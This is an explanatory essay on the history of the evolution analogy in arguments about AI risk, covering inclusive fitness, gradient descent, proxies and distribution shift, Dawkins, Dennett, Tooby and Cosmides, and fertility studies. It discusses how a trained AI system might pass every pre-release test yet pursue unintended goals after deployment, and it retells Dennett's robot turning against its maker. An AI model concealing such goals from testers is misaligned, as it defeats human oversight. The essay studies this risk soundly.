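# Evolution and inclusive fitness in the case for AI risk: the history of an argument

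## Inclusive fitness and the outline of the argument

The evolution analogy, an argument in the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), compares how natural selection produced human goals with how training produces the goals of an AI system. Natural selection favoured traits that spread the genes behind them. Yet people want sweets, friendship, music and sex with contraception, and some of these do little or nothing to spread anyone's genes. Since the early 2000s, writers on AI risk have cited this mismatch as evidence that a process that optimises for one thing can build a mind that wants others. If they are right, a company could train an AI system to be helpful and end up with one that scores well on every test of helpfulness but pursues something else.

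The argument is older than the AI systems it now concerns. Many of the people who first used it imagined a future AI as a program with a goal written by its programmers. Today's leading systems get most of their behaviour from training, which resembles natural selection much more than programming does. People still disagree about whether that change made the comparison stronger.

### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

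Natural selection happens wherever organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The successful variants become more common, new variants appear among their descendants, and the process repeats. Over many generations, this can produce an organ as intricate as the eye, which the English clergyman William Paley took in 1802 as evidence of an intelligent designer. *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* (2007), an essay on how Darwin's theory replaced Paley's, describes natural selection as "creative, although not conscious".

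Evolution is a search in the sense that many variants arise and the ones that do well remain, but it has no foresight. Mutation produces new variants regardless of what the organism needs, and selection can only sort the variants that exist at a given time and place. Selection does not favor a variant that lowers reproduction now, even if it would be useful in ten thousand years. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts Darwin's suspicion that the first breeders of plants and animals changed them in much the same way, by selecting without any goal for the breed.

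The simplest measure of success under selection is the number of offspring an organism leaves. This measure does not easily explain a bird's alarm call, which makes the caller slightly easier for a predator to notice but makes a nearby bird much safer. The British biologist Hamilton worked out how such behaviour could spread in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964). Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that leads its bearer to help relatives can become more common even if the bearer has fewer offspring. Hamilton called an organism's effect on the spread of its genes its inclusive fitness. This counts the organism's own offspring and the help it gives to relatives' reproduction, with that help weighted by relatedness.

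The weight, relatedness, is the chance that a relative carries a copy of a given gene by descent from a shared ancestor. For a full sibling it is 1/2, because the gene came from one of the two parents, and that parent had an even chance of passing the same copy to the sibling. For a first cousin it is 1/8, because three things must be true, each with an even chance: the gene came from the parent related to the cousin, that parent's sibling also has it, and that sibling passed it to the cousin.

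People calculating inclusive fitness often forget to subtract the offspring that survive only because of help from others. Suppose a bird raises four chicks, one of which survives only because a neighbour brought an unusual amount of food, and also helps its sister raise two more chicks than she could have raised alone. Its inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + ½ × 2 = 4. The subtraction prevents the helped chick from being counted twice, once for the parent and once for the neighbour. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, add that one subtracts only the help that departs from what the average member of the population receives.

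From this comes Hamilton's rule. A tendency to help evolves when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and *c* is the number the helper loses. Suppose an act of help costs the helper one offspring and gains the recipient three. If the recipient is a sibling, the left side is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, and the tendency spreads. If the recipient is a cousin, it is ⅛ × 3 = 0.375, and the tendency dies out. A cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for every one lost. Hamilton put it vividly: in his model world, nobody would die to save any one person, but everybody would do so to save more than two brothers or eight first cousins. He was describing imaginary organisms whose genes strictly fix their behaviour, and real animals are looser than that.

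Inclusive fitness is also a little idealised. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, points out that one can assign an inclusive fitness to an individual only if the effects of different helpers simply add up, which is at best approximately true in real populations. Biologists still argue over whether selection maximises inclusive fitness, or anything at all. For the evolution analogy, it is mostly enough to say that selection favoured traits only according to their effect on the spread of genes.

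### Why a trait evolved and what the organism wants

Hamilton wrote that, under his model, each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" matters because he was not making a claim about what goes on in an animal's head. Wild and West likewise write that selection leads organisms to look *as if* someone had designed them to maximise fitness. When they describe an animal as having a "change of heart" about leaving home, they add that the phrase is only a device.

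The biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler left his New Hampshire property one August night to fly south. His answer, as *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* reports it, was that the bird's ancestors had shown the same heritable behaviour and reproduced successfully. The bird did not need a goal of reproducing, or any other goal. Biologists now distinguish *proximate* explanations, which describe the mechanism at work in the animal, from *evolutionary* ones, which describe how the animal came to have that mechanism. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, calls the distinction a core principle of evolutionary medicine. The two kinds of explanation do not compete, and *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on explanations of human evolution, observes that many apparent disagreements disappear once the disputants see that they are answering different questions about the same trait.

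The taste for sugar has fairly well-understood evolutionary and proximate explanations. Animals that routinely eat plants have working receptors for sweetness, while many strict meat-eaters have lost them. *The Bamboo-Eating Giant Panda (Ailuropoda melanoleuca) Has a Sweet Tooth* connects this pattern with the need to find plants rich in calories. On the proximate side, Breslin (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Food Review and Human Taste*, describes receptor cells in the mouth that send signals to the brainstem, where reflexes of acceptance and rejection begin. Newborns accept sweetness innately, even those born without most of their brain.

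An infant in that condition cannot be reasoning from a desire for descendants to a liking for sugar. It likes sugar because ancestors who liked sugar reproduced more successfully. Later writers call an organism seen in this way an adaptation-executer, meaning that it acts on traits that once aided reproduction and does not aim at reproduction. Adults are a harder case because they can think about reproduction, and many of them very much want children. But even for an adult, "sugar fed her ancestors" and "she likes the taste" are both true explanations of why she ate the honey.

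### Training objectives, gradient descent and programmed goals

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. Developers write a *training objective*, a score that the training process uses to adjust the parameters, rather than setting them by hand. The score is called loss when lower is better and reward when higher is better. A language model, for example, gets a high loss when it gives a low probability to the word that comes next in a text, and a game-playing system might get a reward of 1 for each win. The score is part of the training procedure, and the network need not contain any description of it.

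*Gradient descent* is the usual way of improving the score. It repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

θ_new = θ_old − η × ∇L(θ_old)

The term ∇L, the gradient, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the minus sign moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Consider a network with one parameter, *w*, that multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a step of size 0.1 moves *w* to 2.6. The output is then 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. Another step brings *w* to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. Training a large model repeats such steps with billions of parameters and many examples. Each step adjusts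 the parameters to lower the loss on the current examples and, like natural selection, takes no account of what the system will encounter later.

The older picture of advanced AI leaves all of this out and assumes a *hard-coded utility function*, which programmers write explicitly into an AI for it to maximise. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Traditional chess programs worked in roughly this way. The programmers gave a queen nine points, a rook five and a pawn one, and the program looked ahead for moves that led to a high total. Anyone could read the code to see what the program was maximising. The risk with such a machine is that the programmers specify the wrong utility function. With a trained network, a further risk is that the developers choose exactly the right training objective and still do not know what the network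 has come to pursue, because none of its parameters is labelled as a goal.

### The mapping and the four claims

The evolution analogy lines up the biological story with the machine-learning one as follows.

| In evolution | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training, usually by gradient descent |
| Inclusive fitness | The training objective |
| What humans want | The goals a trained system has learned |
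| The environment of human ancestors | The situations that occur in training |
| The modern world | The situations the system meets after its release |

A hard-coded utility function does not fit into this table. If programmers supply the goal directly, there is no training process between what they specified and what the machine pursues, so nothing corresponds to the step where selection for gene-spreading produced a liking for sugar. The match is also loose because people choose a training objective for a reason and can change it when they dislike the results, whereas nobody chose inclusive fitness. And a human brain keeps learning after birth, which raises the question of whether training a network resembles the evolution of a genome or the education of one brain, and much of the later dispute depends on the answer.

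Writers have drawn four different conclusions from the comparison, often in the same breath:

1. Selecting for one thing can yield a mind that wants others.
2. What that mind will want is hard to predict.
3. Its wants will be many and irregular.
4. The gap between its wants and the thing selected for may show only when the mind grows capable or its surroundings change.

The four claims need different amounts of support. Claim 1 is only that something *can* happen, so one genuine case is enough, and humans look like such a case. Claims 2 and 3 are about what such minds will generally be like, and one species is thin evidence for that. Claim 4 is the one that worries people who test AI systems, because it implies that a system could behave well in every test before its release and badly afterwards. The four claims don't cover whether the resulting wants would be harmful to anyone. Showing that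 they would be takes a further argument about what a capable system with unintended goals would do.

Hendrycks (2023) makes a separate argument from evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He holds that AI systems will themselves compete, vary and get copied, and that selection among them will favour selfish ones. He is predicting what will happen in populations of AIs in a market or an arms race, whereas the evolution analogy concerns how training gives a single system goals.

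### An invented example: sweetness and reproduction

In a hypothetical example, a creature's ancestors met 100 kinds of food. The 40 sweet ones helped the eater reproduce, and the other 60 did not. The creature earns a point for each helpful food it eats and each unhelpful food it leaves.

One possible creature follows the rule "eat what is sweet", and another follows "eat what aids reproduction". Both eat the same forty foods, leave the same sixty and score 100 out of 100. Selection works through results, and theirs are identical, so it cannot favor either rule.

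Then a calorie-free sweetener arrives. The creature that follows sweetness eats it and gains nothing, while the creature that follows reproduction leaves it alone. That is only one mistake on a list of 101 foods, but if the sweetener is cheap and turns up in half of all meals, the creature that follows sweetness chooses correctly only half the time, though nothing about it has changed. In the field's terms, sweetness was a *proxy*, something that went along with the selected quantity in the past and that the creature pursues in its place. The sweetener brought a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those in which it later acts.

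The example shows how claim 1 could be true, because a perfect record is compatible with a rule about something else. It does not show that selection would produce the sweetness rule, since the story stipulates both creatures. That would require another premise, such as that a receptor on the tongue evolves more easily than an understanding of reproduction. This premise is plausible for early animals, but it is less clearly a guide to a network trained on a large body of biology texts. The example also covers only an eating rule, which is much simpler than a mind.

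For claim 2, we can add ten new foods instead of one. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which of the ten to eat, all consistent with a perfect record on the old hundred, so an observer cannot predict the creature's choices from the record alone. But the count overstates the difficulty, since most of those patterns correspond to no mechanism that a tongue would have. A biologist who had examined the creature's taste receptors could have predicted its fondness for the sweetener quite well. The difficulty of prediction depends on how much the observer knows about the mechanism as well as the record, which the example doesn't specify.

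The example does not illustrate claim 3, because the creature has only one rule and claim 3 says that wants will be many and irregular. It does illustrate the half of claim 4 about changed surroundings. To illustrate the other half, the creature would have to invent the sweetener itself, as humans did, so that its own growing ability caused the two rules to diverge.

The fruit of the African plant *Pentadiplandra brazzeana* is a close natural counterpart. It contains brazzein, a protein that tastes intensely sweet to humans but provides little energy. Guevara, Veilleux and colleagues compared the gene for part of the sweet receptor across 57 primates and other mammals, looking at the two positions needed to taste brazzein (*Potential arms race in the coevolution of primates and angiosperms*, 2016). Most of the African primates have the version that responds to it, so the plant can probably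 "trick" them into eating its fruit and spreading its seeds for very few calories in return.

Western gorillas are an exception. They eat a lot of fruit, but nobody has observed them eating this one, and they carry mutations at both positions. Guevara and colleagues suggest that the mutations could be a counter-adaptation to the false signal, though their statistical test found no sign of positive selection on the gene in the gorilla lineage. If they are right, the gorillas show a limit of the invented example, which ends when the sweetener appears. Once the sweetener is in the environment, the two rules no longer score the same, and selection can begin to favour creatures that leave it alone. The counterpart in machine learning would be to add the troublesome case to the training data, which developers can do only for cases they have thought of or already met.

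Learning can override even an innate liking within one lifetime, so human behaviour can change faster than selection would change it. Breslin reports that pairing the taste of sugar with nausea can make sugar unpalatable, though it still tastes sweet. Such learning needs a signal that something has gone wrong, which can be weak or late. Breslin notes that where energy-dense food is plentiful, the taste for sugar has helped to cause obesity and diabetes. For the roughly one billion people with very low food security, the same taste still helps to identify food worth eating.

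## Biologists and philosophers on people departing from their genes' ends, 1976 to 2004

Biologists and philosophers wrote about people departing from their genes' ends long before anyone worried about the goals of a trained AI system. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the British biologist Richard Dawkins described living bodies as "survival machines" for the genes inside them. This raises the question of how much a gene can control such a machine once it is running.

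Genes have very little moment-to-moment control over behaviour. They act by controlling which proteins a cell makes, a process so slow that building an embryo takes months, whereas an animal that has seen a predator has to move within a fraction of a second. Dawkins therefore compared genes with programmers, who have to finish their work before the program runs. The best that genes can do is to build a fast computer in advance, the nervous system, and equip it with rules for whatever it is likely to meet. Bibliomania's study guide to *The Selfish Gene* quotes him: "Genes are the primary policy-makers; brains are the executives". Because no set of rules could cover every situation, genes also build in a capacity to learn.

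The programming is a metaphor, since selection has no foresight. An animal inherits advice suited to its ancestors' world, and its brain applies it to the present one.

Dawkins wrote that if we understand what our genes are up to, we may have the chance to "upset their designs", which no other species has ever aspired to do. He ended the book by saying that we can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators", a replicator being anything that gets copied, such as a gene. The call to rebel presupposes claim 1, that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants others. The programmer comparison explains how this could happen, but not how far we should expect the mind's wants to differ from what was selected for.

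### Working out what nature maximises

Nearly twenty years later, in *God's Utility Function* (1995), Dawkins asked what one could infer about nature's purpose from the things it builds. He used reverse engineering, which means assuming that someone designed an unfamiliar object and asking which purpose would best explain its parts. An archaeologist of the future could butter bread with a slide rule, but would infer that it was made for multiplication, because that purpose explains the sliding middle section and the logarithmic spacing of the marks, and buttering bread does not.

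He borrowed the term "utility function" from economics and used it for whatever a person, a government or nature maximises. An observer can only infer nature's utility function, because nobody has written it down the way programmers write down a hard-coded one.

The inference is easy to get wrong. A cheetah's teeth, claws and leg muscles suggest a designer who wanted antelopes to die, while an antelope's legs suggest one who wanted cheetahs to starve. Dawkins's solution was that selection maximises the survival of DNA, and DNA survives by making cheetahs kill and their prey escape.

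His best evidence is waste that a planner acting for the good of the species would avoid. In one population of elephant seals, 4 percent of the males accounted for 88 percent of the copulations, while the rest ate more than half of the food. Such a planner would produce far fewer males, yet the sexes are usually about equal in number. The biologist Ronald Fisher had explained why. Every pup has one mother and one father, so all the males together have exactly as many offspring as all the females together. If 50 males and 100 females produce 200 pups, the average male has four and the average female has two. A tendency to bear sons will then spread until the numbers even out. Harems don't change this balance. If one male in ten fathers all the pups, a son has a one-in-ten chance of having ten times the average number of offspring, so on average a son still has as many offspring as a daughter.

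No seal aims at this ratio, and Dawkins reminded his readers that a mother's "decision" is shorthand for some genes becoming more common than others. Nature's utility function describes the process that shaped the seal, so finding out what a seal wants requires studying the seal. He treated human wants as a separate matter too. He thought an observer should be able to infer a person's own utility function from a lifetime of behaviour, and that it may turn out to be a weighted sum of many things. He gave no reason to expect that function to match nature's.

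Dawkins also criticized his own use of this method. The American biologist Adrian Wenner doubted that honeybees read the dance in which a returning forager indicates the direction of food. Dawkins was derisive, purely because he thought such an intricate dance had to be useful. James Gould then tested it by blacking out the eyes of the dancing bees, so that they danced by gravity while the bees following them took their bearings from a lamp. The followers read the dance by the lamp and got a wrong direction, which Gould could control precisely. Wenner was mistaken, but Dawkins admitted that he himself would never have bothered with the experiment. Assuming good design is a useful way to come up with hypotheses, but people can easily forget to test them.

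Natural selection also favours economy, which helps explain why an animal might end up with a crude rule. Dawkins retells a story, probably invented, in which Henry Ford has inspectors search scrapyards for Model T parts that never fail. They find that the kingpins always have years of life left, and Ford orders worse ones. Similarly, if a bone in a monkey never breaks, a mutant that puts less calcium into it can use the calcium for other bones or for milk. The earlier invented example of a creature that followed sweetness assumed that a taste receptor evolves more easily than an understanding of reproduction. Selection for economy supports that assumption. As long as sweetness reliably marks good food, a brain that works out how each meal affects the animal's descendants is more elaborate than it needs to be. Whether gradient descent economises in the same way depends on what is easy for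 a neural network to learn, which we can't infer from monkeys' bones.

### A robot to guard a sleeper

In 1987 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett published a thought experiment built around the problem of setting a machine up in advance. He meant it to settle where meaning comes from. Several philosophers, including John Searle and Jerry Fodor, held that human thoughts are about things in their own right, but that a machine's internal states are about something only because people made the machine or use it for some purpose.

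Dennett began with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. For some years, Panama minted a coin that such machines cannot tell from a quarter. If someone chooses the machine for its ability to accept the local coin and ships it to Panama, the internal state that used to mean "quarter" means "quarter-balboa", and accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. His opponents readily agreed about the machine, because they thought people were a different sort of thing.

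So he offered them a more sophisticated machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Something has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for about four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to take an interest. You could install the capsule permanently at a well-chosen site, like a plant, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a road there. Or you could put it inside a giant robot that moves about like an animal, finding energy and avoiding danger.

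You will be unconscious and unable to steer, so the robot has to make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, it will also compete with their robots for fuel and will need to judge when an alliance is worthwhile. You give it one ultimate goal, to preserve you, and leave it to work out the subsidiary goals. Some of these may take a century, and some may be foolish despite your best efforts as an engineer. Another robot might even persuade it to put some other mission ahead of yours. Your robot could end up acting against your purposes or destroying itself.

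On the view Dennett opposed, this robot's states would have only borrowed meaning, however well it planned, bargained and reported on itself, because someone had built it to serve their own ends. Dennett replied that the same would then be true of us. If Dawkins was right, human beings are survival machines that exist because they preserved genes, so our thoughts would also have borrowed their meaning from genes, which don't think at all. He also observed in passing that our interests as we see them may diverge from those of our genes, just as the robot's projects may diverge from the sleeper's.

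Dennett conceded one large difference between the two cases. The sleeper is a conscious engineer who thinks ahead, and natural selection has no such engineer. He answered that selection can favour a design for a reason without anything representing that reason. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is excellent, since the eggs contain its competitors for food, but the chick surely has no inkling of it.

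The concession matters more to the evolution analogy than it did to Dennett's argument. His sleeper gives the robot the right goal, and things go wrong through bad planning or bad company. In this respect the robot resembles the older picture of AI, in which the utility function is hard-coded. The cuckoo illustrates claim 1 better, because nothing ever gave it the goal of spreading genes. Training a neural network falls between the two cases, because the developers think ahead, as the sleeper does, but gradient descent does not.

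Fred Dretske, another philosopher in the dispute, thought that the robot might acquire meaning of its own by learning from experience once it was in service. Fodor objected that this would need a sharp line between the period when a state is gaining its meaning and the period when the robot can use it wrongly. Dennett agreed with Fodor's objection, and held that where the evidence supports several readings of what a state is for, there is no further fact to discover. When a frog swallows a lead pellet, for example, we can say either that its eye wrongly signalled a fly or that it correctly signalled a small dark moving thing. If Dennett was right, there may also be no further fact about what a creature, or a trained network, *really* wants when the evidence supports several readings.

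Many philosophers dismissed the idea. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, wrote that their dismissal dumbfounded him, because nobody contested the biology behind the idea. He thought people could disagree about how much it mattered that selection had shaped bodies to serve genes, but not about whether it had.

### Adaptation-executers and fitness-maximisers

Researchers on human behaviour disagreed about what followed from that biology. Some expected people to act so as to maximise their inclusive fitness in whatever circumstances they now find themselves. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems comes from a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, applied to different conditions. Austin Hughes had argued a year earlier that a biological explanation of present behaviour should appeal to that behaviour's current contribution to fitness,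 and that past advantages were a weak substitute. Tooby and Cosmides open *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) by quoting both men, and then argue that this approach gets the causes wrong.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that a behaviour's effects on fitness today cannot explain why anyone has the mechanisms behind it. An organism receives its genes at conception, and selection shaped those genes in earlier generations, when the conditions the organism would grow up in still lay in the future. Selection going on now will affect the design of later generations. On their account, if people behave in ways that spread their genes, it is because the present still resembles the past in the respects those mechanisms depend on.

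Tooby and Cosmides thought people mistake evolution's "goal" for the organism's because they are fond of explaining things by purposes. Selection works by feedback, which looks a little like goal-seeking, and some mechanisms in the mind really do seek goals, so the two are easy to confuse. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that organisms want things, in the sense that some mechanisms represent a state of the world and regulate behaviour until it comes about, but they thought it a mistake to assume that this state must be fitness.

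Their worked example concerns incest. Inbreeding is harmful because it can bring together two copies of a damaging gene and increase the load of disease. Among human ancestors, children who grew up in close contact were usually relatives, so early closeness reliably indicated kinship. Selection therefore appears to have produced a mechanism that makes people lose sexual interest in those they lived with during the first several years of life. Israeli kibbutzim, which were communal settlements, later raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from the earliest ages. These children grew up without sexual interest in one another, although they would have made suitable partners.

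Close contact was a proxy for kinship, and the communal nursery was a distribution shift. The case complements the example of sugar, which people pursue, because here a proxy made people avoid something that could have served their genes. It also fits claim 4, because nobody could have distinguished the proxy from kinship while families raised their own children.

A researcher who saw people as fitness-maximisers would look for some hidden benefit in the avoidance. They might suggest that strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy. Tooby and Cosmides complained that one can always construct such an account by adding details of the situation. The complaint is fair, but it can also apply to their own side, since someone who explains behaviour by ancestral conditions may be tempted to imagine convenient ones.

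The anthropologist Donald Symons had been making the same argument, and the two of them took their name for the rival approach, the "adaptiveness program", from him. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) argued that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past. It implies that particular features of past environments lasted long enough for selection to shape the trait in response, which may be wrong.

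The critic Paul Turke replied that nobody can observe the past, and that talk of the ancestral environment treats it as uniform and featureless. Tooby and Cosmides answered that the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" is a statistical composite of the conditions that bore on a particular trait, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected fitness, rather than a place or a period. The eye therefore has a different one from the language faculty. They also argued that the difficulty of measuring the right thing does not justify measuring the wrong one. I think most readers will accept their logic.

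 In practice it leaves their explanations less secure wherever the evidence about ancestral life is thin, as it is for much of social life.

Tooby and Cosmides gave their best-known statement of the view in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992): "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." They explained that selection cannot adjust an individual organism's behaviour to suit a particular situation. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates this with taste. If our taste buds maximised fitness, a person who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later popularised Tooby and Cosmides's phrase among people concerned with AI.

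An adaptation-executer could still leave as many descendants as possible if its surroundings had stayed the same. How far modern people fall short has to be measured from data on how many children they have. An adaptation-executer's behaviour can also be predicted. Someone who knew about the incest mechanism could have predicted the effect of the communal nurseries, as with the taste receptors in the invented example, and this counts against a strong reading of claim 2.

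Claim 3, that the wants will be many and irregular, has more support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* says the programme treats the mind as a collection of mechanisms, each present because it helped ancestors with some recurrent problem. A mind like that would care about many things. But this picture was disputed. Dunbar, for one, suspected that fewer than ten human traits would prove truly universal.

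### Siding with the person

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich took up the call Dawkins had made at the end of *The Selfish Gene*. He wanted to show how people could use rational thought to serve their own goals when these conflict with their genes' interests. Much of his account relies on an image he adapted from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who claimed that genes will always keep culture on a leash.

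A bacterium is on a short leash, because its genes may specify precisely what the cell does in given circumstances. Longer-lived and more complex animals need a longer leash. Stanovich contrasted a driver, who steers her car directly, with the NASA engineers who sent a rover to Mars. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover from Earth, so the engineers had to give it some general goals and a flexible intelligence. Dawkins's genes face a similar problem, though their delay comes from protein synthesis rather than distance. A longer leash gives the machine more room to do things that don't benefit its makers.

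The human brain has some systems under tight genetic control and others under looser control. Stanovich called the automatic responses "the autonomous set of systems", which includes hunger, thirst, sexual responses and some built-in habits of reasoning. A slower analytic system can override them, as when someone who craves fat and sugar decides to eat less of both.

This brought Stanovich into conflict with evolutionary psychologists as well as with those who saw people as fitness-maximisers. Psychologists had catalogued many apparent errors in human reasoning, and some evolutionary psychologists defended them as adaptations to the ancestral environment. Stanovich thought this defence was inadequate, because a habit of thought that served our ancestors' genes well can still serve a living person badly. Whether the habit counts as an error depends on whose goals one uses to judge it, and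 he used the person's.

Following Dawkins, Stanovich counted memes as replicators alongside genes. Memes are ideas and practices that spread when people copy them from one another, and they can harm the people who carry them. This makes it harder to say what rebelling would involve. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because he was brought up to believe that helping Jim is wrong. We want Huck to follow his gut reaction and help Jim. Stanovich answered that Huck had absorbed the ideas behind his guilt without reflecting on them. He admitted that there is no neutral standpoint for such reflection, so people have to examine some of their goals in the light of others and revise them bit by bit.

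The British psychologist Susan Blackmore had ended her own book on memes with the words "there is no one to rebel." In a review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, she accepted nearly all of Stanovich's argument but asked why anyone should side with the vehicle, meaning the human being who carries the genes and memes. Stanovich himself denied that the brain contains an inner self who is in charge, and without one she saw no special reason to put the vehicle first. She thought one might rationally prefer the whole ecosystem, the long survival of human genes, or the great works of science and literature.

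Her objection is about whose goals should win, and Stanovich does seem to assume, rather than argue, that the person's should. The objection doesn't dispute the factual claim that people's goals diverge from their genes' interests, and the evolution analogy relies only on that claim. A simpler problem is that the word "rebellion" implies an order to defy. If people are adaptation-executers, there is no such order, and a couple using contraception are acting on desires that selection left them with, in a world where those desires no longer reliably lead to children.

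None of these writers was forecasting the goals of trained AI systems. Dennett came closest by imagining a robot that turns against its maker's purposes, but he used it to make a point about human thought, and an engineer had designed the robot's ultimate goal. Dawkins and Stanovich sided with the survival machine and hoped it would escape its genes' control. The later argument reverses these sympathies, because when the machine is an AI system, people are in the genes' position and fear a rover that pursues its own projects. Unlike genes or Dennett's sleeper, however, people are awake and can examine the machine while they build it.

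## Do people maximise their fitness? The evidence since 1986

The evolution analogy depends on a fact about people, that they want things other than the spread of their genes. Tooby and Cosmides argued for this from the way selection works, but one can also look for its effects by counting children and grandchildren. It helps to separate three statements that people often run together:

- People do not consciously aim at fitness.
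- Their behaviour leaves them with less fitness than other behaviour open to them would.
- Their wants still track fitness to some degree.

All three claims could be true at once. Someone could leave as many descendants as possible without ever thinking about it, or think about little else and fail. Birth records are therefore good evidence of how far people fall short of maximising their fitness, but poor evidence of what they consciously aim for.

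### Vining's problem

Sociobiology is the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. According to Daniel Vining's *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), its fundamental postulate is that individuals exploit favourable environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. If so, people with more money and success should have more children. Vining reviewed the evidence from modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, success and measured aptitude had fewer children.

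People who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, were the exception. Vining complained that sociobiologists cited these cohorts most often to support the postulate, although the cohorts before and after them showed the inverse pattern. Liu and Lummaa (2013) date evolutionary biologists' interest in falling birth rates to his challenge.

The journal printed replies alongside the article. Euan Macphail subtitled his "No cause for surprise or alarm", and John Hartung called his "Proximate mechanisms and distal objectives", which is roughly the distinction Mayr drew about the warbler. Hillard Kaplan and Kim Hill raised a measurement problem. Census data usually record the children a woman has borne or those in a household, so a rich man who fathers children in two marriages can look less fertile than he is.

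Vining titled a further response *Relative fitness is enough* (1987). Selection does act on relative fitness, or how many descendants some people leave compared with others. If every family halved in size, nobody's share of the next generation would change, but the shares do change when rich and poor people in the same population have different numbers of children.

Later studies have found an inverse link between social success and number of children in some places but not in others. In Chile, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that women of higher social position had fewer children. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* finds the opposite pattern among conscripts. In its comparison of brothers, the men with the lowest test scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while those with the highest had 0.14 more.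 But even a positive link would not show that people maximise fitness, because the rich could have more children than the poor and still have far fewer than they could raise.

### Could small families produce more descendants?

People can maximise their fitness by having a small family. A bird that lays too many eggs may raise fewer chicks because it can't feed them all, and birds tend to adjust the number of eggs they lay to maximise the number of surviving young. Similarly, if a couple can provide for three children so well that each has three of their own, they end up with nine grandchildren, compared with six for a couple whose six children each have one.

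Some researchers proposed that having few children might maximise later descendants in modern societies, because schooling and property are expensive and children who get them start ahead. The benefit could take several generations to appear, as each passes its advantages to the next. For a long time this hypothesis rested mainly on mathematical models. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies asked whether low fertility could be adaptive in the long run without examining people's actual behaviour.

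The hypothesis can be tested. It predicts that the number of later descendants people have will rise with their number of children up to a fairly small family size, and then fall.

### The tests in New Mexico and Sweden

Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues published a test in 1995, using men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. According to *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002), interviewers held 7,107 short interviews between 1990 and 1993, and longer ones with 1,325 of the same men. Asking men directly dealt with part of the measurement problem in census data.

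The 1995 test compared men from small families with men from large ones. If a couple has two children instead of four, each child must have twice as many children for the couple to have the same number of grandchildren. The men from small families had more education and income, but not more children. Their parents apparently ended up with richer but fewer descendants.

This test covered too few generations to rule out a benefit that arrives later. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, also considered such sampling opportunistic and potentially biased, though Kaplan and colleagues call their sample representative. Goodman and colleagues followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Swedish registers let them trace 96 percent of the cohort, along with all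 their registered descendants up to the end of 2009.

They estimated each person's fitness by adding up, over all living descendants:

relatedness × expected number of further children

The expected number depended on the descendant's age, sex and existing children. A granddaughter who could expect two more children would add ¼ × 2 = ½, and a son too old to have more would add nothing.

Estimated fitness rose in an essentially straight line with the number of children a person had, without peaking or levelling off even for the largest families. The number of children correlated with estimated fitness at 0.84, and the number of grandchildren at 0.97. Members of the cohort had 1.7 children on average, and Goodman and colleagues concluded that the optimum for fitness was far higher.

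Small families did improve the descendants' social position. People whose parents had one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than people whose parents had seven or more. The advantage reached the parents' great-grandchildren but shrank with each generation. Parental family size explained 2.0 percent of the variation in education among the children, 1.1 percent among the grandchildren and 0.3 percent among the great-grandchildren. Because the advantage is fading, it is hard to believe that it will produce more descendants in still later generations, though a defender of the adaptive hypothesis can always say that it will.

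The study covers only one generation from one part of Sweden, and family sizes were not assigned at random. Healthy people may have both more children and more successful descendants, which would hide a disadvantage of large families. Splitting the cohort by their parents' social position left the line straight in both groups, but this only partly addresses the problem.

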